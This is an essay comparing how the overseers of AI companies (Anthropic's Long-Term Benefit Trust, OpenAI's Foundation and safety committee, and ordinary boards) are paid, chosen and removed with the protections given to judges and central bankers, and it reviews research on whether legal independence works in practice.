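# Financial independence for AI lab overseers: lessons from judges and central bankers

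## Why would an AI lab's overseers need financial independence?

Some companies that develop advanced AI have overseers, meaning directors, trustees or committee members whose job includes restraining the executives on safety. The company often pays its overseers, has a say in choosing them or can change their powers, so the executives may be able to penalize overseers who refuse them. An overseer has financial independence when nobody affected by the overseer's decisions can raise, cut or end the overseer's income or budget in response.

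Suppose that an AI company has a new model ready for sale. A competitor will release a similar one within weeks, and the company expects the launch to bring in several hundred million dollars by the end of the year. Its safety team has found that the model sometimes gives real help to a user who wants to make a dangerous pathogen, and thinks that a fix would take three months. The chief executive considers the risk small and wants to launch now. The board is split, and one director has the deciding vote. She may think about nothing but the evidence. Still, money could bend her decision in at least seven ways:

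- The company can cut her fee next year.
- Her term ends in the spring, and the people who decide on renewal want the launch.
- Whoever has the votes to dismiss her can do it before the term is over.
- An investor has let her know that a well-paid seat at another firm will be waiting for her. Nobody needs to attach a condition to it.
- Her committee has no money of its own, so it cannot hire outside experts to repeat the safety team's tests, and she has to vote on whatever account the executives give her.
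- Shareholders may sue her personally over the lost profits, while the company decides how much insurance she has and whether to pay her lawyers.
- She owns shares in the company, and they will lose value if the competitor gets ahead.

Shares differ from the other items on the list because their price can fall after a no vote without anyone retaliating. A director who holds shares could fully meet the definition of financial independence and still lose a lot of money this way, so rules on conflicts of interest have to accompany rules against reprisal.

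The other pressures can influence overseers even if no one deliberately applies them. The Supreme Court made this point in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), its ruling on President Trump's attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Court reasoned that if any misstep, past or present, could serve as a pretext for removal, a governor would know it, and this would affect what she said and how she voted. The size of the effect must depend on the person. A retired executive may not notice a lost fee but may care a great deal about the next board seat, while an academic who gave up a post to serve could depend on the fee for most of her income.

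The power of her vote depends on the body she sits on. A board of directors, which shareholders normally elect, hires the chief executive, can dismiss them, and has the final say on the company's largest decisions. In a trust, trustees hold property or a legal power for a stated purpose. Trustees who can elect directors, like those of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, restrain a chief executive indirectly. They cannot stop a launch themselves, but they can elect directors who would. A board committee is a small group of directors that the full board has given a task, such as reviewing new models for safety. It can block a launch only if the board has given it that power.

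### Why judges and central bankers are the comparison

The state pays judges and central bankers, and both must sometimes decide against it. A judge may have to strike down a law passed by the legislature that sets her salary. A central banker may have to raise interest rates, making mortgages more expensive, a few months before an election. Donald Kohn (2026), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, said that politicians who control monetary policy find it hard to keep prices stable because they have elections to win. He recalled that Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon pressured the Federal Reserve chairs of their day, largely in private, and added that inflation often follows when central banks give in.

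Like the judge, the director in the example rules on the conduct of the people who pay her. She also has to weigh, like the central banker, a gain this quarter against a harm that may come later and would fall partly on people outside the company.

Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument about pay in *The Federalist 79* (1788), an essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. "A power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will," he wrote, so courts could never be separate from a legislature that granted them money whenever it pleased. He also thought a general promise of pay was not enough, because some state constitutions already required "permanent" salaries for judges and legislatures had found ways around the word. The federal text is harder to evade, since under it a judge's pay "shall not be diminished during their continuance in office". This is a salary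 guarantee, a rule that nobody may reduce an office-holder's pay during the term.

Congress can raise judges' pay but cannot lower it for a judge already in office. Hamilton thought it impossible to fix a sum in the Constitution, since a salary that seemed extravagant in his day might be far too small half a century later. The president's pay can neither rise nor fall during a term, and Hamilton attributed the difference to the president's short, four-year term. He did not discuss how a legislature that cannot cut judges' pay can still reward them with a raise or let inflation erode their salaries. A salary guarantee alone therefore does not make judges fully financially independent.

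Hamilton ranked pay second, after "permanency in office". Tenure is how long an office-holder is entitled to serve, including any right to renewal. Under the rule Hamilton defended in *Federalist No. 78*, federal judges serve "during good behavior", which in practice means for life unless the House of Representatives impeaches them and the Senate convicts. He opposed a power to remove judges for inability because the line between ability and inability is so vague that personal and party enmities would decide the cases. He also opposed New York's retirement age of sixty, partly because a judge who lost the post late in life would have no other way to earn a living.

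The president appoints the seven governors of the Federal Reserve, with the Senate's consent, for 14 years each rather than for life. Their terms are staggered to end in different years so that no one can replace the whole body at once. One term ends every two years, so a president can expect two ordinary vacancies in a four-year term, plus any that resignations create.

They also have for-cause protection, which means they can be dismissed only on grounds such as misconduct or incapacity, and not for disagreement. The Federal Reserve Act uses only the words "for cause" and lists no grounds. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court declined to define the phrase completely but required a "substantial threshold", notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. The vote for that outcome was five to four, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of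 Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The Federal Reserve also sets its own budget, free of congressional control.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has the most systematic scheme. About every two years, it checks whether EU countries that have yet to adopt the euro legally protect the independence of their national central banks. The ECB's *Convergence Report, June 2026* divides that independence into four kinds. The right-hand column below applies each kind to an AI company.

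| Kind | Requirement for a national central bank | Nearest equivalent in an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A clear legal objective, price stability, that prevails over all others, and the means to pursue it | A written safety mandate that outranks profit |
| Institutional | No outsider may give instructions, vote on decisions, insist on prior consultation, or approve, suspend, annul or defer a decision | Executives and investors can neither instruct overseers nor block their decisions |
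| Personal | A term of at least five years for the governor; dismissal only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job; a right to challenge dismissal in court; no conflicting interests | Fixed terms, for-cause removal, an outside forum for appeals, no shares |
| Financial | Enough money and capital to do the job, with no outsider able to use either as leverage | A budget that executives cannot cut |

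The ECB uses "financial" more narrowly than the definition at the start of this section, to refer only to the institution's resources. It covers officials' pay under personal independence, which bars a government from changing the law on pay to influence sitting officials. As a rule, changes to that law should apply only to future appointments. An overseer needs both protections, because a director with a secure fee but no money for tests still depends on the executives.

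Some national central banks are limited companies with shareholders. The ECB sees a risk that an owner, public or private, will use shareholders' rights or other means to influence these banks' decisions, and it says the law should limit that influence. An AI company that wants the same result has to write the limit into its own charter and contracts, and its owners usually have a large say over both.

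An overseer of AI safety would need independence from both the company's managers and its investors, since a chief executive and an investor can want the same launch. When Hamilton proposed a national bank in 1790, he wanted it under "a private not a public Direction", as the Supreme Court recounts, because directors who answered to private stockholders could resist a government in need of quick money. In an AI company, the stockholders may be the ones in a hurry. Any such arrangement therefore has to settle whom the overseer should be independent from, a question the legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown takes up in *Independence and Institutional Design* (2020). He draws it from a 1991 article on company boards by Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman, who wanted outside directors, those who do not work for the company, to be more independent of managers than of shareholders, and complained that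 they were far more independent of shareholders.

### Protection on paper, in practice, and without power

Formal independence is set out in a law, charter or contract. Actual independence shows in how overseers behave and how others treat them. An overseer can have either one without the other. A director whose contract fully protects her may still check with the chief executive before every vote, while a director with no protection may vote as she sees fit and accept the consequences.

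Central bankers take seriously the difference between independence in law and independence in practice. Kohn said that legal protections alone are insufficient, and that the Federal Reserve also relies on norms, including the principle that policy disagreements are not grounds for dismissal. In its 2025 convergence report, the ECB likewise reserved the right to consider how governments apply national law as well as what the law says, and expressed particular concern about signs of pressure on central banks' decision-makers. Conti-Brown is more sceptical. He holds that complete separation from interested parties is impossible. Company directors, he notes, were as likely in 2020 as ever to share social and ideological ties with managers, and salary protections do not remove such ties.

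Independence is also different from power. A judge's order binds the government, and a vote of the Federal Reserve's policy committee sets interest rates. An overseer in a company might have a guaranteed salary, a long term and a generous budget, but no right to do more than send the chief executive a memo. The company would not need to punish her, because it could ignore the memo. Power without protection may not work any better. OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the board's members left.

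### Caputo's proposal for safety teams

A board's power also depends on information, which in an AI company comes from the staff below it. Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, starts from this point in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024). He argues that the teams that test models need protection, not only the board.

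His example is OpenAI as it stood in October 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities, for instance in biology and hacking, and reported to a Safety Advisory Group. The group decided whether to pass a case on to the company's leadership and the board, and what to recommend. Leadership then chose what to do, and the board could veto its decision. But the chief executive appointed the group's members and only had to consult the board, membership rotated every year, and no rule protected anyone from dismissal. If the testers saw a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. So when the board needed facts to check the chief executive, it relied on people he had picked.

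Caputo would change this by borrowing from independent agencies, the US government bodies whose heads the president could not freely dismiss. The safety teams would report directly to the board, which would have to ratify their members' appointments. Members would be protected from removal. The company would set aside money for the teams that did not depend on its continued growth, much as the Federal Reserve funds itself with interest from its government securities, so that members could stand up to the chief executive without fearing for their livelihoods. He admits that this would slow decisions and use resources that the company could have spent on useful products. He also thinks outside regulation would still be necessary.

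The proposal is right to focus on employees, because one who lives on a salary is more exposed to most of the pressures listed above than a director with other income. But the design is only a sketch, and Caputo does not specify the fund's size, the length of term or the grounds for dismissal. He also does not address shares. An employee with savings in company stock would still lose money from a delay, even in a secure job.

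Caputo's two main models were the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, but the commission has since lost its protection. On 29 June 2026, the day of the *Cook* decision, the Supreme Court held that protecting the commission's members from dismissal without cause violates the Constitution. This overturned a 91-year-old precedent and lets presidents dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve, as Mark Sherman (2026) reported in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*. The ruling rests on the separation of powers within the government, so it does not stop a company from promising its safety staff the same protection.

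But a company can withdraw its promise. In Caputo's plan, the safety teams get their independence from the board, and a later board could take it back. Owners with enough votes to replace the directors could do the same. An override is any procedure that lets shareholders, founders or others change or end an overseer's powers without the overseer's consent. Caputo's plan contains no rule against overrides.

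## How are overseers at AI labs paid, chosen and removed today?

Under the default rules for US companies, shareholders control the directors who oversee the company. Anthropic described those rules in 2023, when it announced a trust meant to depart from them. Shareholders elect the directors, can remove them and are the only people with the right to sue them. Companies often pay directors partly in shares so that directors gain when shareholders do. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has this kind of board, as do Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

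The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the company's directors, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company. Both companies are public benefit corporations, which must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. That status legally allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, but it does not make them answerable to anyone except shareholders. Anthropic gave this limited accountability as its reason for adding the trust.

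| | Ordinary board (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft) | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers | The company's directors | Five trustees, with one seat empty in late October 2026 | The Foundation's directors, nearly all of whom also sit on the company's board |
| Who chooses them | Shareholders | Sitting trustees, in consultation with the company | Sitting directors |
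| Term and removal | Shareholders vote every year and can remove a director | One-year terms under the 2023 rules; the trustees vote on who serves | The other directors can vote a director out, as they did with Sam Altman in 2023 |
| Pay | Cash and shares, published every year | Reportedly hundreds of thousands of dollars a year | Listed in the Foundation's annual tax return |
| Shares | Directors usually hold some | Trustees hold none, and the trust's own share has no economic value | The Foundation itself owned about 26% of the company in October 2025 |
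| Powers | Hire and dismiss the chief executive; final say on major decisions | Elect and remove four of seven directors; advise; receive notice of some major actions | Appoint and remove the company's directors; a safety committee can halt a release |

### How Anthropic's trust got its majority

The trust owns one Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, this share lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. The share carries no right to the company's money and no vote on the other matters that shareholders decide, and it has no expiry date. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the trust held 1,000 such shares until 17 September, when the company merged them into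 one.

The trustees gained their power over Anthropic's board in stages. Under the original plan, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. Anthropic wanted the chance to correct an experimental design before it had full force. The board has since grown to seven seats. The trust's appointees became a majority in April 2026, when the trustees chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to Anthropic's announcement.

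The majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. That left six directors, of whom the trust had elected three: Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other three were the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

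Suppose this board had voted on launching the model described in the previous section, which sometimes helps users make a pathogen. If the trust's three directors had wanted the delay and the other three had not, Dario Amodei could have decided the matter. Directors need not vote in blocs, and Hastings might have sided with the Amodeis, or Razavi against them. But overseers can lose their voting majority without any executive acting, because the trustees are slow to fill a seat. The S-1 defines the majority by "authorized" seats, so an empty seat still counts toward the formal majority.

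Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company planned to reallocate its board seats on that date. The trust elects four directors. The holders of ordinary public shares and the seven co-founders elect the other three, including both Amodeis, according to a Reuters report republished in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The co-founders have 50.1% of the votes in those elections, so they can fill all three seats if they agree. On the blogger Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the co-founders and employees together can also overrule the trust.

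### What the trustees can decide

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), points out that the S-1 gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They therefore influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. In the launch example, they could urge the board to wait. If it refused, they could dismiss up to four directors and elect others who would vote for a delay. That might work if the launch were planned for next quarter, but it would be much harder if the launch were only days away, because the trustees would first have to learn of the problem, agree among themselves and find people willing to serve.

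A Wall Street Journal article described the trust as more powerful than this. Four days before the filing, Theo Francis wrote that it could block important decisions; the Swiss magazine Bilanz carried the piece in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). In 2023 Anthropic described a narrower power, a right to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. loops also found this right in the charter and gave two examples of what triggers it: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The right is not a veto, but it gives the trustees time to act through their directors, and with four loyal directors out of seven the effect could be similar.

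Trustees also have less formal ways to influence the company. They often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). The trust also writes a closing commentary in the Public Benefit Report, which the company plans to publish every year (Anthropic, 2026). A critical commentary could embarrass executives in front of customers and regulators, which may influence them more than a private warning. However, the commentary appears in the company's own report, after the company's sixteen-page account of its progress.

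### Who the trustees are, and for how long

Anthropic's board picked the trust's first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen new members themselves. They do this "in consultation with the company", as Anthropic put it in July 2026, which could mean that executives are told the name shortly before it is announced, or that they must approve it.

July's announcement was about Ben Bernanke, who held a protected office himself as chair of the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 2022. A Federal Reserve governor serves for 14 years, but Anthropic's trustees had one-year terms under the rules announced in 2023. In October 2026, loops still described the terms that way but warned that the trust agreement might contain further rules on selection. One year is well below the European Central Bank's five-year minimum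 for the head of a national central bank.

A one-year term is less dangerous if the people deciding on renewal have nothing to gain from the overseer's vote. Here the other trustees decide, and they hold no shares either. A trustee can therefore annoy the chief executive and still be renewed, but she has to keep the goodwill of three or four colleagues. If most of them prefer a quiet relationship with the company, a lone dissenter could lose her seat within months.

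Turnover among the trustees has been high. Of the first five, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left in August to become an Anthropic executive, leaving the trust with three members. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, took one of the two open seats in October (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The other was still empty when the company filed to go public. The fourth trustee is Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

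Anthropic's S-1 lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise. In 2023 the group included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems doing what people intend. The four trustees in late October 2026 were a global health executive, a national security specialist, an economist and a physicist, none of whom came from that kind of work. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A physicist can learn to read a model evaluation, but trustees who cannot judge the evidence themselves have to rely on someone who can, and most people with the necessary access work for Anthropic.

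### What the trustees earn

According to the July announcement, the trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, do not share in its profits and receive pay "only for their time and service". The announcement does not give the amount, but Weinberg and Pau put it at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, citing one person familiar with the matter.

That is a large fee for a part-time post. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Fontaine runs his think tank, Stubbs is a professor and Bernanke is a fellow at the Brookings Institution, so they would all still have work if they lost it. They can afford to say no, but that depends on how used to the money they have become, and a few hundred thousand dollars could easily match or exceed a professor's salary.

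The fee could make the trustees dependent on whoever can change it, and neither the announcement nor Weinberg and Pau identify who that is. If the executives set the fee each year, the trustees are not financially independent, even if they own no shares. They come closer to independence if the trust agreement fixes it. It is also unclear whether payment for "time and service" means more pay for extra work. Anthropic expects Bernanke to contribute to its economic research as well as oversee the company. If trustees earned more for such work, the people assigning it could reward trustees they liked. A flat annual fee would remove this problem.

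Until recently, outsiders could not check any of this, because the trust did not have to make public filings and its agreement was secret. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the agreement was published as an exhibit to the S-1, along with a contract on directors' pay. Publication helps an overseer because journalists and shareholders can see if the company breaks a written promise to her.

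A ban on owning shares would not by itself stop gifts to organisations that trustees lead. Anthropic has put about 5% of its stock, worth about $75 billion at the company's $1.5 trillion valuation, into a Public Benefit Fund for donations and other support. Its co-founders have also each pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. Two of the four trustees run nonprofits that depend on donors. Even if no one offers them a bribe, they can see that the largest new source of charitable money is tied to the company they oversee.

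### The directors and the safety committee

The description "financially disinterested" applies to the trustees, not to the board. Dario and Daniela Amodei each own about 240 million shares, by Lichtenberg's count. The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so each sibling has roughly 1.4%, worth about $21 billion at the November valuation. If a three-month delay lowered the share price by 1%, each would lose about $210 million on paper. Their pledge to charity reduces the personal loss, but the fifth that each plans to keep would still fall in value by over $40 million.

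According to Ya Libnan, Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options, and Daniela Amodei received $16.4 million. They were paid as executives, though both are also directors. The trust's appointees can outvote them on the board if all four of the trust's seats are filled.

The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report. Both are trust appointees, so no executive sits on the committee. Its small size is a drawback, because one of the two members also runs one of the world's largest drug companies and probably can't spend more than a few days a month on Anthropic's models. The committee presumably depends on staff to identify what needs its attention.

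Executives can sit on another committee, the one for nominations and corporate governance. Nasdaq, where Anthropic lists its shares, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust, an outside body, has that power. The company used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, though the trust still makes the final decision on its own four directors.

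Directors' terms will change if the founders' special share lapses, which happens when fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. The board would then split into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so no shareholder could replace all the directors in a single year. Most large US companies have instead moved to electing every director annually, which makes directors more responsive to shareholders.

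### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 after long talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. Its nonprofit parent became the OpenAI Foundation and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general also required the directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Anthropic's directors, by comparison, have to balance the two.

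The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power of any overseer described here. It can demand extra precautions before a launch, and it can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee at the time of the reorganisation. He sat on the Foundation's board and could attend the company's board meetings only as an observer. In the pathogen case, the committee could stop the launch itself, while Anthropic's trustees would have to replace directors and rely on the new ones to stop it.

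But nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, and Altman selected the current board, according to Fortune (2026). The Foundation's power to remove the company's directors is a weak check when it would have to remove its own members. Kolter's position was a useful exception because a committee chair who has not voted for a launch as a company director has no earlier vote to defend.

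One critic told Fortune that the directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023", the year the board dismissed Altman. He did not expect them to do anything drastic soon, but worried that their successors might be less friendly to the company, as he said had happened at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. From a safety perspective, that freedom is the purpose of the arrangement. OpenAI's overseers have a great deal of formal independence, but directors whom the chief executive chose might not use it against him.

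The Foundation also has money at stake. After the reorganisation it held about 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and planned to spend an initial $25 billion on health research and on protecting society from harms caused by AI. Even a director who owns no shares may see a delayed launch as taking money from medical research. Anthropic's trust does not have this problem, since its one share pays nothing. The law makes the Foundation more open about pay, because a US charity has to list what it pays each director in a public tax return.

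OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. This could matter to the safety committee, because directors who must follow the mission on safety questions need it to mention safety clearly. Fortune's critic thought the change mattered less than it might seem.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

None of these four has a separate body that elects directors to protect safety. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and its executives answer to Alphabet's management and board. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

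Weinberg and Pau note that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls more than half of the votes with less than 15% of the shares. He can therefore elect or remove the directors who are supposed to restrain him. Meta funds an outside Oversight Board through a trust, but that board rules on posts and accounts, not on whether to release an AI model. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before it went public in June.

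Microsoft has one vote per share and no controlling owner. Its directors are much less dependent on the chief executive than Meta's are, but they depend on investors, who elect them every year and may want a launch as much as he does.

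## Does independence written into law change what courts and central banks do?

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee are too new to judge by their results. Countries have had similar legal protections for judges and central bankers for much longer, and since the 1980s economists and political scientists have compared those laws with what followed. In rich countries, central banks with more formal independence tend to have lower inflation. Elsewhere the law predicts very little, and judges with strong legal protections are hardly more likely than others to be protected in practice.

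### How to score a central bank's law

Most researchers measure formal independence by reading statutes and scoring them. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, built the scoring system that is still the most widely used. They read the central bank laws of up to 72 countries for each decade from the 1950s to the 1980s, scored each law from 0 to 1 on 16 criteria, and combined the scores using weights they thought plausible.

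| Part of the law | Weight | Full marks | No marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's term | 5% | More than eight years | Under four years, or as long as the appointer likes |
| Governor's appointment | 5% | The bank's own board chooses | One or two members of the government choose |
| Governor's dismissal | 5% | The law provides no way to dismiss | The government can dismiss at will |
| Governor's other posts | 5% | No other government office allowed | No rule |
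| Policy | 15% | The bank sets policy, has the last word on its legal objectives and takes part in the government's budget process | The bank has no say |
| Objectives | 15% | Price stability comes first, and the bank prevails in a conflict | Price stability is not among the goals |
| Lending to the government | 50% | The bank may not lend | No legal limits |

Lending matters so much here because a central bank creates the money it lends, so a government that can borrow from it freely can pay its bills with new money and push up prices. The governor's personal protections make up only a fifth of the score, and the index does not cover the governor's pay or the bank's own budget.

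In the 1980s West Germany scored highest, at 0.69, and the United States scored 0.48. Industrial and developing countries had almost the same median score, about a third of the maximum, although many developing countries had far higher inflation. Japan scored only 0.18 and had inflation of about 3%, while Argentina scored 0.40 and had some of the worst inflation in the world.

### Counting how often the governor changes

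Argentina's law gave the central bank governor a four-year term, but governors traditionally offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. Between 1950 and 1989 they lasted about a year on average. Cukierman and colleagues therefore also measured actual independence by how many times a year a country changed its governor. The rate ranged from 0.03 in Iceland, where the job changed hands once in 29 years, to 0.93 in Argentina.

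They expected independence to suffer once turnover passed 0.2 to 0.25 changes of governor a year. That rate means an average stay of four or five years, about as long as most governments last between elections. A governor who will probably leave before the government does is easier to influence and has little reason to start a policy whose benefits come later. The legal term of office had surprisingly little to do with how long governors stayed. The legal term and the decade together explained only about 7% of the variation in turnover.

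The same turnover rate can be calculated for a company. Anthropic's trust has five seats and has lost five trustees in about three years, or roughly 0.3 departures per seat per year, slightly above the range that worried Cukierman and colleagues. But this rate counts a trustee who was pushed out the same as one who, like Cuéllar, left for another job. Low turnover can be just as hard to interpret, because an obedient central bank governor may keep the post for decades.

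### Newer indices and the bank's own money

*The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* (Romelli, 2022) added 26 items to the original 16, including a dozen on the central bank's finances. *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) then extended the scores to 155 countries from 1923 to 2023, and found that laws were still moving towards more independence.

Romelli gave six areas equal weight. Finance is one of them and has twelve items, so a bank's exclusive right to approve its own budget counts for just 1.4% of the total. Adrian, Khan and Menand (2024), in *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence*, considered this far too low for such an important power and asked central bankers to set the weights. Of the 193 monetary authorities they approached, 87 replied, mostly through their governors or chief lawyers.

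Of the survey's 87 respondents, 64 called financial independence critical, more than for any other kind of independence. The survey defined it as a bank having its own capital and reserves and controlling what it pays to the government. About 62% called the governor's independence critical, and only half said the same of the governing body's. People who run central banks have an interest in well-funded central banks, so the survey is better evidence of what insiders fear than of what works.

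Adrian and colleagues also changed how protections add up. Under the 1992 system, a governor whom the board appoints for ten years, and who may hold no other office, earns three quarters of the marks for the post even if the government can dismiss the governor for any reason. The new index gives no partial credit. A governor counts as independent only with all of the following:

- a term longer than the electoral cycle
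- an appointment in which someone outside the executive branch has a part
- dismissal only for cause
- pay
- no other high office

Only 25% of the 151 authorities they scored passed this test for the governor, and 17% passed a similar one for the governing body. Anthropic's trustees would get full marks for appointment on the older scale because they choose their own successors. On the newer scale, a one-year term alone would probably reduce their score to zero. Even this stricter test covers only whether officials are paid, not who can cut their pay.

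### Inflation fell in some places and for some laws

The classic finding comes from Alesina and Summers (1993), who compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*. West Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3% inflation a year, while Spain and New Zealand, near the bottom of the scale, averaged roughly 8%. Independence had no clear relation to growth or unemployment, so low inflation did not seem to harm either.

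Cukierman and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 21 industrial countries. They estimated that having West Germany's legal score rather than Belgium's was associated with about three percentage points less inflation a year. In the 51 developing countries, the law made no visible difference to inflation, but the turnover of central bank governors did. If a country that changed its governor every five years had 10% inflation, their figures imply about 21% for a similar country that did so every two years.

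They also tested which parts of the law mattered in the industrial countries and found that the limits on lending accounted for the whole result. The rules on the governor's term, appointment and protection from dismissal, and on policy and objectives, added nothing significant. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly complained that researchers tended to neglect a bank's freedom from financing the government, even though it seemed to drive the results.

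This matters for a company because a lending limit protects the decision more than the person making it. A governor who is legally barred from lending needs less courage to refuse, since the finance minister cannot lawfully ask for the money. A company's nearest equivalent would be a charter clause banning the launch of any model that fails a specified safety test. In the pathogen example, the chief executive would then have to argue about the test instead of pressuring one director. That might be easy, because experts can disagree about whether a model gives real help with a weapon, whereas anyone can see whether a bank has made a loan.

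Campillo and Miron (1997) found in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* that central banks' legal independence explained little of the difference in inflation once they accounted for economic conditions such as openness to trade. But Voigt, Gutmann and Feld (2014), in *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence, a Dozen Years On*, cite a 2010 review by Klomp and de Haan that pooled the existing studies and found that the link between independence and lower inflation held across different indices, periods and methods.

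In *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, Acemoglu, Johnson, Querubín and Robinson (2008) offered a reason for the mixed results. Where courts, parliaments and voters already restrain a government, its policies are not very distorted and a new central bank law has little to fix. Where nothing restrains the government, it can ignore the law. They found that reform reduced inflation most in countries between these extremes. They also found that governments that had given up control of the central bank tended to spend more, which they called a seesaw effect.

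By this argument, a new safety committee would change little at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace the directors who created it. It might do more at a company where founders, investors and a trust already share power. But the seesaw could occur there too, if executives who need permission to launch a new model start calling their releases minor updates.

### Courts often lack the independence that the law gives them

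Courts have no equivalent of the inflation rate, so Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt looked at economic growth. They reasoned that people invest more when they trust a court to hold the government to its promises. They built two indices for each country's highest court. The index of formal independence has twelve items, including who appoints the judges, how long they serve, whether anyone can cut their salaries and how hard the constitution is to amend. The index of actual independence uses events over several decades to score eight items, which cover how long judges really stay, whether their pay has kept up with inflation, what has happened to the court's budget and whether the government carries out rulings. A country that has removed a judge early even once scores zero on that item.

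Voigt and colleagues found a correlation of −0.01 between the two indices across 114 countries, so knowing a country's laws would not help predict how it treats its judges.

Economic growth was associated with courts' independence in practice, but not with their independence in law. Feld and Voigt's *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence* (2003) found this in 57 countries, and Voigt and colleagues confirmed it in a sample of up to 104, using growth from 1990 to 2008. They estimated that a country with a completely independent court would grow 1.3 percentage points a year faster than one with a completely dependent court. A more realistic improvement of one standard deviation was associated with growth 0.3 points faster.

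Some of this could be an illusion. Voigt and colleagues admit that a country might score well because its dictator has filled the court with friends and relatives, whom he has no reason to dismiss or pay less. Growth could also raise the score, because a government with rising tax revenue can more easily maintain judges' salaries and court budgets.

In *Making Judges Independent*, Feld and Voigt (2004) examined the items in the indices separately, using data from 73 countries. Three items of actual independence stood out for their links with growth: judges stayed as long as expected, governments seldom changed the number of judges, and judges earned competitive incomes. Among the formal items, writing the court's procedures and the judges' term into the constitution had a modest positive link with growth, while rules on salaries had no apparent effect. This is rare evidence on pay separate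 from the other protections, but it is weak because, with about twenty items and 73 countries, a few items will look important by chance.

Melton and Ginsburg (2014), in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, found that the only formal protections that led to actual independence were the rules on selecting and removing judges, which worked in combination. This is probably because a president with either power can still control the courts, by appointing loyal judges or removing disloyal ones. Similarly, if a company protected its overseers from dismissal but let the chief executive pick them, the chief executive could still choose loyal ones.

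The effect was strongest where other institutions check the executive branch and, more surprisingly, in authoritarian regimes. The second finding counts against the view of Acemoglu and his co-authors, who would expect an unrestrained ruler to ignore the rules. One possible explanation is that courts in democracies are already fairly independent, so a new rule has less to improve.

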